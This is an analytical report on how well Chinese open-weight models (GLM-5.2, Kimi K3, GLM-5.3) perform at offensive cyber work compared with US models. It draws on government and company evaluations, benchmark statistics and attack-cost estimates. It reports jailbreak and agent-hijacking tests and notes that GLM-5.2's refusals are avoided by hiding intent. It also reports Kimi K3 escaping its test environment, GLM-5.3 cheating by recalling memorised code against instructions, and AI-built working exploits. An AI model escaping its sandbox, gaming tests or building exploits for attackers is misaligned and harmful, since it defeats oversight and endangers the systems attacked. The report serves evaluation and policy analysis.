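| ExploitBench | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (held-out) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
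| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The top two rows at first seem inconsistent with a four-month lag. Mythos Preview captured more than two and a half times as many capabilities on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, and GPT-5.5 solved 31 percentage points more of the capture-the-flag challenges. Both American models came out only about two months before GLM-5.2.

The two findings are compatible because they compare GLM-5.2 with different models. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on the capture-the-flag challenges, much closer to the 46% that Opus 4.6 scored in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro than to GPT-5.5's 70.5%. Frontier performance jumped two months after Opus 4.6 came out, so GLM-5.2 is a short time behind the frontier but far below it in score.

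"Similar to Opus 4.6" is approximate. The match comes from CAISI's combined cyber scale, and the agency's table of results has no column for Opus 4.6. With 285 challenges, scores of around 40% have a standard error of about three points. The difference of almost seven points between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is less than twice its standard error, so luck could account for much of it, but not for a gap of 31 points.

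GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score amounts to an average of about 3.4 of the 16 capabilities per flaw, fewer than the five that cover reaching and triggering it. Its typical result was far from a working attack on the browser engine. Mythos Preview averaged about nine capabilities, the total number in the three lowest levels.

Anthropic's researchers describe the April jump similarly in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), calling Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. This is a company's claim about its own product, though CAISI's independent scores lend it some support. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both failed all 100 exploitation tasks in an internal Anthropic test. That result is consistent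 with the two models being about equal, but because both scored zero, the test can't show whether one is better.

GLM-5.2 may be relatively better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in two security evaluations, the model matched leading American ones at investigation and at finding vulnerabilities. ExploitBench doesn't test the ability to find flaws because it starts from known ones.

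Z.ai published no cyber results of its own, but it claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but disputes the comparison with Opus. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on the held-out PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. The gap was only about four points on the public SWE-Bench Verified. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern.

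Every model scored between 95% and 100% on the three mathematics tests in CAISI's assessment. CAISI used a short instruction from Z.ai on how to format the answer, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The instruction affected scores more than the choice of model did, which is a good reason not to read much into small gaps on any of these benchmarks.

### What an attack costs

The open-weight models were cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. AISI estimated the cost of a full 100-million-token run on a range at the developers' advertised prices, and the cost per task on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

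| Model | Full range run | Per task, against its match |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 costs a little over half as much as Opus 4.6 for a full run and about 40% as much per task. A full run of DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about one seventieth as much as an Opus run.

A low price per attempt saves money only if enough attempts succeed. At $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 is cheaper per success as long as it succeeds at least 40% as often. For DeepSeek V4 Pro against Opus 4.5, the threshold is just over 2%. These thresholds assume that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, which probably favors the weaker model, because a stuck model tends to continue until its budget runs out. AISI's per-task figures leave out all such failures.

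One Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek V4 Pro runs. On the range, whether the extra attempts help depends on why the model fails. If DeepSeek completed an attack in 1% of attempts, 71 attempts would give it about a 51% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^71). If it can't do one of the required steps, every attempt will fail, no matter how many are run.

The advertised prices also depend on a discount that a private copy may not get in the same form. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and hosting companies charge less for the part they have already processed. Digital Applied (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for already processed input and $4.40 for output. At the full input price, 100 million tokens would cost $140. A cost of $46 at these prices means that more than four fifths of the tokens were charged at the lower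 rate.

Someone who runs the weights privately pays for machines by the hour instead, even when they are idle. A server with eight H200 chips could cost less than the list price for a group that keeps it fully occupied, but much more for someone who launches a single attack. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, so its computing costs may have differed from these estimates. An attacker who wants the low price advertised by Z.ai or DeepSeek must send every request to a company that can read it.

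### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. The jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers.

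By contrast, the model never refused in a CAISI test that left the purpose unstated. The test used ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model had to develop an exploit step by step, and counted how many messages it would complete before refusing.

GLM-5.2's training seems to have taught it to recognise bad intentions more than dangerous work. This is partly unavoidable, because a defender who wants to know whether a flaw is serious may ask for the same exploit as a criminal. But it makes the refusals easy to avoid, since an attacker has no reason to say what the exploit is for. American developers add filters that examine the work itself. CAISI left those filters on when it tested the safeguards on the public versions of the American models, but it tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a private user would run it.

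AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of either Chinese model. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but not consistently.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive cyber work and dual-use biology. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it.

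SaferAI's finding on cyber work is consistent with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks resembled exploit development more than open requests for help with a crime. GLM-5.2 does sometimes refuse, as CAISI's test of 30 requests shows. The two groups' biology findings are harder to compare. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than American models but less often than the other Chinese models it tested, so GLM-5.2 must have declined some of them. The choice of questions could explain why the two groups' results differ.

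SaferAI also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in cyber and biology. The cyber gap looks wider in CAISI's scores. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after GPT-5.5 but still scored 31 points lower on capture-the-flag challenges and 19 points lower on ExploitBench. SaferAI's cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 is also weak because Opus 4.7 didn't complete the cyber benchmark.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document in the hope that an AI agent will obey them when it reads the text. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This resistance protects people who use GLM-5.2 as an agent, but not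 the targets of someone who uses it to attack.

Some closed models also have weak safeguards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the same article, Z.ai, which had released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, did not reply to TechCrunch's questions.

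## Kimi K3: the joint British and American test

GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models in cyber ability for only a month. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of how well it attacks software and networks. They tested the model on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine, and on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests but much worse than the strongest American models.

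| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws on which the model reached arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench percentages to one decimal place. They can be converted into the average number of capabilities a model captured per flaw, out of 16. Kimi K3 averaged about five, the number that covers reaching and triggering a flaw. The American models averaged about 12, which is well into the level for reaching memory outside V8's sandbox.

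Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models are unnamed. Their average is far above the 57.2% that Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, so they are probably newer than Mythos Preview, unless the joint test's set-up was more generous. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two publications, six days apart. The agencies don't explain the change, but it suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

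Kimi K3 may still be able to write a full exploit, even though it wrote none for the 41 flaws tested. A model with a 7% chance on each flaw would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty. The flaws are also all in one heavily hardened program. IBTimes UK's *Kimi K3 Beat Claude at Coding, Now It's Allegedly Writing Zero-Day Exploits* reports a claim by the security researcher Chaofan Shou that the model found an unknown flaw in Redis, a database program, and wrote a working exploit for it in 27 minutes. Redis had not confirmed this. If the claim is true, it is compatible with the ExploitBench result, because Redis may be an easier target and the exploit needed a valid login.

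### One finished run in ten

GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, and it was unclear whether it lacked a skill or lost track of its work. Kimi K3's finished run shows that it can do every step on this network at least occasionally, which mostly settles the question for that model. The later steps are harder because, according to TechInformed, they require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a run that reaches step 17 of 32 is less than halfway through the work.

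The finished run also raises the average. If ten runs averaged 17 steps and one reached 32, the other nine averaged about 15. Kimi K3 usually got a little further than GLM-5.2 and completed all 32 steps once.

A single success can result partly from luck or a shortcut. AISI reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and the joint assessment does not describe how the testers checked this run. In a separate evaluation by the security startup Frontier, Kimi K3 left its test environment, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*.

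UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the finished run that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it is inside. A 10% success rate may sound too low to worry about, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give 90%.

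The real rate could be far from 10%, though, because ten runs are a small sample. For one success in ten, the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, which suits small samples, runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. The table gives the chance of at least one success at both ends of that interval and at the observed rate.

| Attempts | If the true rate is 0.25% | If it is 10% | If it is 44.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
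| 1 | 0.25% | 10% | 44.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 41% | 95% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 65% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 12% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The data are consistent with Kimi K3 finishing anywhere from almost never to nearly half the time, but they make it unlikely that it is as reliable as the best American model. If the two had the same true rate, results as far apart as one and seven out of ten would occur only about 2% of the time.

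The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is reasonable on the range, where every run starts afresh and nobody is watching. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. Networks also vary in difficulty. Suppose half of them contain an obstacle Kimi K3 can't get past, and it succeeds 20% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen network is only about 49%, compared with 88% if every network were equally hard.

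An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can avoid some of these problems by trying many networks once each. If the average success rate were 10%, a hundred attempts would produce about ten successes, even if some networks were harder than others. But the 10% figure comes from one artificial network, and nobody has published a rate for real ones.

Low reliability also raises the cost of each success. At a 10% success rate, Kimi K3 needs ten attempts on average to succeed once, which could take up to a billion tokens at the range's limit of 100 million per run. A model that succeeds six or seven times in ten needs about one and a half attempts. Kimi K3 would therefore have to cost about a sixth or a seventh as much per attempt to match that model's cost per success.

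AISI described GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. The first was presumably Mythos Preview, and both are closed models that date from April. If one success is enough to count, an open-weight model therefore did the same about three months after a closed one. The lag would be longer if measured by reliability, but the joint assessment doesn't estimate it.

### A score from one benchmark

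CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on its combined cyber scale, above GLM-5.2 and below the trend for American models. The other models' scores on that scale come from several benchmarks, but Kimi K3's comes from ExploitBench alone. The finished run on The Last Ones doesn't count towards it.

One reason for the wide margin of error is the small number of tasks. ExploitBench records 16 capabilities on 41 flaws, or 656 results per model. A score of 32% would have a standard error of about two percentage points if those results were independent, and about seven if all 16 results for each flaw were always the same. The true figure is somewhere in between, because the results for each flaw are partly linked. A model that can't trigger a flaw, for example, won't get any further with it. Kimi K3's 44-point deficit to the American models is too large to be chance in either case, but its eight-point lead over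 GLM-5.2 could be chance if the standard error is close to seven points. Kimi K3 also completed six more steps than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, which makes the lead more believable.

A bigger problem is that ExploitBench tests only one kind of cyber work. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but behind it on the capture-the-flag challenges. ExploitBench alone would have given CAISI a misleading idea of GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 could be considerably better or worse at web attacks, cryptography or reverse engineering than its combined score suggests.

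### What the tests may have missed

UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests, which they attribute to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup without giving details. Moonshot AI had not yet published the weights, so the agencies presumably couldn't run the model on machines they fully controlled, the way CAISI had run GLM-5.2. A hosted service may limit speed or the length of answers, and a run of 100 million tokens could hit such a limit at many points. Moonshot was so short of computing capacity that it stopped registering new users within days of the launch, though there is no evidence that the shortage affected the test.

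The token limit may also have reduced the model's performance. A model that writes a lot at each step uses up its 100 million tokens at an earlier stage of the attack, even if it would eventually have completed it. AISI has shown that raising such limits changes how capable models appear, and an attacker can set any limit they can afford.

AISI thought it had probably slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the same may be true of Kimi K3. A slight underestimate wouldn't explain gaps of 44 percentage points and 11.5 steps, but with better tools Kimi K3 could plausibly finish two or three runs in ten instead of one.

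The agencies did find out that the model's own safeguards were no obstacle. Kimi K3 attempted both exploit development and the network attack.

AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. Moonshot published them on 27 July, under a licence that, according to TechInformed, puts no special conditions on internal use. After its 12 August update, the joint assessment was still labelled preliminary and covered only the two tests. As of 25 November, AISI's blog listed no follow-up. AISI spent part of the autumn dealing with an incident in its own cyber testing and tightening security, which may have delayed the work.

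Kimi K3 therefore has no published result on AISI's 70 narrow tasks, the basis for the four-month lag reported for GLM-5.2. Irregular has since tested Kimi K3 on its own long attack scenarios, and Moonshot has moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version with reduced cyber functions. A fuller test of the original would still be useful because its weights remain available.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude?

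Kimi K3 did much better in coding rankings than in the joint test. It came first on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on web development, and IBTimes UK reports that it beat Claude on several coding benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain the difference. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would have included plenty of programming but little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. UK AISI and CAISI do not suggest this explanation.

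The hypothesis first requires that Moonshot used Claude's answers. Anthropic has twice accused it of doing so. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published in February, attributed to Moonshot more than 3.4 million exchanges made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

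Anthropic made the second accusation in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives a new total of more than 23 million exchanges. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic believes Moonshot then trained on those answers. This is an inference, since Anthropic can see the requests but not what Moonshot does with the replies.

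The US government has made similar accusations. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He cited no public evidence, and researchers complained about this in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of systematic distillation, according to CyberScoop.

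Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, found that Moonshot AI's model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Its training data therefore probably included text written by Claude, but such text is common on the web, so the finding doesn't show how much Moonshot collected or how.

Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios when NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* was published, and it declined to comment on Anthropic's September report. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

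Sceptics have focused on timing. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who doubts that Moonshot had enough time to build such a capable model from Fable 5's answers. This is a good objection to Kratsios's claim about Fable, but it doesn't rule out training on older Claude models. Anthropic reported millions of exchanges with Claude five months before Kimi K3 came out.

Some evidence also supports the idea that cyber material was missing. Anthropic lists coding, data analysis, tool use, computer use, and vision as targets of the February campaign, but no cyber category. The September report describes campaigns against generally available models, not against Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model for exploitation.

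The contrast that distillation is supposed to explain may be smaller than it looks. Kimi K3's coding reputation rests largely on public benchmarks, and both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on CAISI's held-out coding test than on a public one. The joint assessment did not test coding. Finding a Chinese model for comparison is also hard, because the American agencies accuse DeepSeek and Z.ai of distillation too.

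A model can also be strong at coding and weak at exploitation without being distilled from a rival. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was a strong coding model in February, yet it failed all 100 exploitation tasks in the company's internal test, even though Anthropic didn't have to get past its own filters to train it. Full exploits may require more general ability than ordinary programming does, in which case Kimi K3 could be at a stage that the American models had passed a few months earlier. The missing cyber data may have made its exploitation weaker still, but the published scores aren't enough to separate the two causes.

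## GLM-5.3: building working exploits

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, three weeks after the joint test of Kimi K3. In that test, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 built a full exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on GLM-5.3 in September, the model built a full exploit in about one attempt in eight, almost as often as Mythos Preview, one of the two American models behind the jump in April.

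### More practice for the same base model

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model that predicts text. In post-training, the model practises answering questions and carrying out tasks, and the training reinforces whatever led to good results. Z.ai writes on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of the announcement, notes that DeepSeek had recently improved its V4 Flash the same way.

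In a passage quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai says it moved the model's training away from coding exercises and towards tasks that resemble the work of engineers and researchers. Exploit development suits this kind of training because a program can check whether an exploit gives control, so a model can practise many times without a person grading each attempt.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately included cyber practice in GLM-5.3's training. Z.ai calls the model's cyber capability "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected, but the training gave the company reason to expect some improvement.

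GLM-5.3 came only two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model. An open-weight developer can therefore raise a model's cyber ability considerably without training a new base, which is slow and expensive. GLM-5.3 should also need about the same hardware as GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, but this is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's account and may be the count for the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash.

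Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of what the model could do. During that time, vetted security partners evaluated the model and Z.ai strengthened the safety controls. It then published the weights under the MIT licence. According to Axios, the company acknowledged that it can't control what people do with weights it has released.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2. The table gives the company's own figures, as reported by KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* and gmagazine.

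| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | – | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | – |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | – |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | – |

CyberGym tests whether a model can read source code, find a vulnerability and verify it. GLM-5.3 scored highest of the three models, but by less than one percentage point. A score of 84% would have a standard error of about 1.2 points even on a test with a thousand tasks, so the three are effectively level.

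GLM-5.3 may also find some flaws by recalling code it has memorised. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular, which found memorised code in about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs it examined, even though it had told the model not to reproduce code from memory. A model that remembers the repaired version of a program can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, which wouldn't help with a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Irregular's result doesn't show that this happened on CyberGym, but it is a reason to be careful with any test that uses public code.

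Z.ai also reports finding flaws outside benchmarks. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects and rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. Some were about 40 years old. If the flaws were previously unknown, the model can't have found them by recalling published fixes. But the count is the company's own, and its value depends on how many of the flaws the projects' maintainers confirm.

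GLM-5.3 trails Mythos 5 by a much wider margin when the task is to exploit a flaw. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.7 of the 16 capabilities per flaw, compared with 3.9 for GLM-5.2 and 12.5 for Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, a timed test of exploit development, GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many tasks as GLM-5.2 in six hours but only about half as many as Mythos 5. The additional four hours raised Mythos 5's total by 36% and GLM-5.3's by 24%.

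GLM-5.2's score of 24.4% matches the one in the joint British and American assessment of July. Z.ai may have taken its comparison scores from other publications and run only GLM-5.3 itself. If so, differences in tools or budgets could explain part of the gain from 24.4% to 54.4%, though probably not most of it.

### Four months behind, or six to seven

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI estimated the model's lag behind the frontier at around four months. On 16 October, Epoch AI published an estimate from its Cyber ECI, a version of its capabilities index for cyber skills. GLM-5.3 was again the best open-weight model, but its score matched that of the leading closed models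 from six to seven months earlier.

Their earlier results differ in the opposite direction:

| | Lag in general ability | Lag in cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | about six months (GLM-5.2) | about four months (GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) |
| Epoch AI | four months (average for the best open-weight models since January) | six to seven months (GLM-5.3) |

CAISI's figures suggest that Chinese models are closer to the frontier in cyber work than in general, while Epoch AI's suggest the opposite. Neither organisation reports the longer lag for both cyber and general capabilities, so the difference probably has more to do with which tests each uses and how it converts scores into months of lag than with one being stricter.

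Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April, four months before GLM-5.3 was announced. Six to seven months before the announcement was January or February, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether an open-weight model has caught up with the April jump. In July, AISI had declined to predict whether one would.

The lag also depends on which closed model GLM-5.3 is compared with, as it did for Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's general index. If GLM-5.3 falls between the closed models of February and April, the lag is six months measured from the February model, which it outperforms, and four months measured from the April model, which does at least as well.

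GLM-5.3's score also depends on which tests are used. CAISI's cyber scale for GLM-5.2 combined ExploitBench with three other sets of tasks. If CAISI kept that scale, GLM-5.3's large gain on ExploitBench would have raised its score considerably. An index that gives more weight to other skills would place the model lower. SC Media reports that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on security benchmarks other than CyberGym.

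The two-week delay in releasing the weights can't explain much of a two-to-three-month difference. For exploit development, four months is the better-supported estimate because GLM-5.3 can be compared directly with Mythos Preview. Z.ai's ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, and Anthropic ran both models itself.

### Fifty exploits against fifty-six

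Anthropic ran each model 410 times on ExploitBench, an average of ten attempts for each of the 41 flaws. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 produced an end-to-end exploit in 50 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%).

To see whether luck could produce that difference, assume at first that all attempts are independent and that both models have the same true success rate. The best estimate of that rate is p = 106/820, or 12.9%. The standard error of the difference between two sets of n = 410 attempts is

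√(2p(1 − p)/n) ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

The observed difference is only about 0.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that amount in more than half of such comparisons.

The attempts aren't independent, however, because they repeat the same 41 flaws. A model that exploits a flaw once is more likely to exploit it again than to exploit a randomly chosen other one. Ten attempts at one flaw therefore reveal less about a model's general ability than single attempts at ten flaws would. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by

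1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts per flaw and ρ measures how similar the results for one flaw are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 410 attempts are worth about 75 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 5.5 points.

That correction is probably too severe for this comparison. Both models faced the same flaws, so some of the luck in which flaws the benchmark includes cancels out. Calculating how much would require the results for each flaw. But with ten attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview's entire lead of six successes could come from a single flaw, and an advantage on one flaw is weak evidence of how the models would compare on others.

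The test therefore gives no good reason to think that Mythos Preview is better than GLM-5.3 at this task, though it doesn't prove that they are equal. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from three points in GLM-5.3's favour to six points in Mythos Preview's. A six-point difference would mean that Mythos Preview succeeds about one and a half times as often as GLM-5.3.

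### Attempts and flaws

Success rates of 12% and 14% are not directly comparable with the July result, in which the strongest American models reached arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, or 49%. Anthropic's figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, whereas CAISI counts the flaws on which a model reached a milestone at least once, even if its other attempts at the same flaw failed.

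Based on the published totals, GLM-5.3's 50 successful attempts could cover anywhere from five to all 41 of the flaws. The number would be five if the model exploited those flaws every time and the rest never. If every flaw were equally hard, with a 12.2% chance of success per attempt, it would exploit about 13 flaws when given three attempts at each, and about 30 when given ten.

Converting the number of flaws exploited into a success rate per attempt is more informative than the reverse. Lee and Brumley's original benchmark allows three attempts per flaw, or 123 in all. If the July test did the same, a model that exploited 20 flaws succeeded in between 20 and 60 of the 123 attempts, or 16% to 49%. Even the minimum is above the 12.2% for GLM-5.3 and the 13.7% for Mythos Preview. However, the set-ups may have differed, so the minimum alone would be weak evidence that the July models were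 better.

The capability scores are stronger evidence for that. The unnamed American models averaged 76.2% in July, while Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, so it may have been one of them. It is the clearest example of an American model still well ahead in exploit development. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also well ahead of GLM-5.3 in Irregular's tests of long attacks.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which represented the frontier in April. GLM-5.3 appears to have caught up with that model at exploiting browser flaws, but by August Anthropic had a much stronger one.

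### Exploits outside ExploitBench

The flaws ExploitBench tests are public, and GLM-5.3 has a record of reproducing code from memory, so tests with private or recent material are an important check.

Anthropic used one private test, its internal Binary Exploitation benchmark, in which a model tries to gain full control over what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on four of 100 randomly selected tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports scores of 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also scored zero.

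GLM-5.3's four successes and Mythos Preview's six are far too few to rank the two models. GLM-5.3 is very probably better at building working exploits than the other open-weight models, although it failed 96 tasks out of 100. If GLM-5.3 and the four models that scored zero were all equally able, and each had tried 100 tasks, one model would get all four successes less than 1% of the time.

Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. The exploit goes further than ExploitBench's highest level, which only requires control inside the browser engine. In other sessions, the researchers found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices.

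In a separate experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was given public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, and combined them into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

These sessions show what GLM-5.3 can do with expert help, but not how often it succeeds. Anthropic's researchers are unusually good at choosing targets and noticing when a model is on the wrong track. Twenty minutes of their help may matter more than it sounds, and a less skilled attacker might need many more hours or fail.

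On 29 October, Epoch AI provided evidence from outside Anthropic that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits. The model could do this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and the victim would have to click only once. Firefox is open source, so a fix can appear in its public code before users receive the update that contains it, and anyone who reads the fix in the meantime can work out what it repairs.

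This result also weakens the objection that ExploitBench is unrealistic because it gives the model the patch as well as the flaw. An attacker has much the same help whenever a project publishes its fix early. Recent fixes are also less likely than old ones to be in a model's training data, so it is less likely that GLM-5.3 succeeded here by recalling them.

### Who gains from the comparison

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Z.ai gives away a competing product. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic is campaigning for AI regulation and considering a stock market listing. A finding that a free Chinese model is dangerous could help Anthropic's sales, its campaign and its listing. Anthropic also designed the private benchmark, chose the comparison model and ran the tests.

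Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3 are close to CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview, which supports the central claim. This is not very reassuring, because both Z.ai and Anthropic benefit from high scores for GLM-5.3. Z.ai wants its model to look capable, and Anthropic wants it to look like a threat.

Organisations that sell neither model provide better support. CAISI's estimate of four months is consistent with Anthropic's result, although CAISI belongs to a government that is in dispute with Z.ai and other Chinese developers over distillation. Epoch AI's index gives a less dramatic picture, but its Firefox test confirms that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits for a major browser. This ability is now well established, but the claim that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview depends mainly on the two companies' figures and applies to one kind of task.

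Fasano and colleagues give safeguards as much weight as ability. They bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders.

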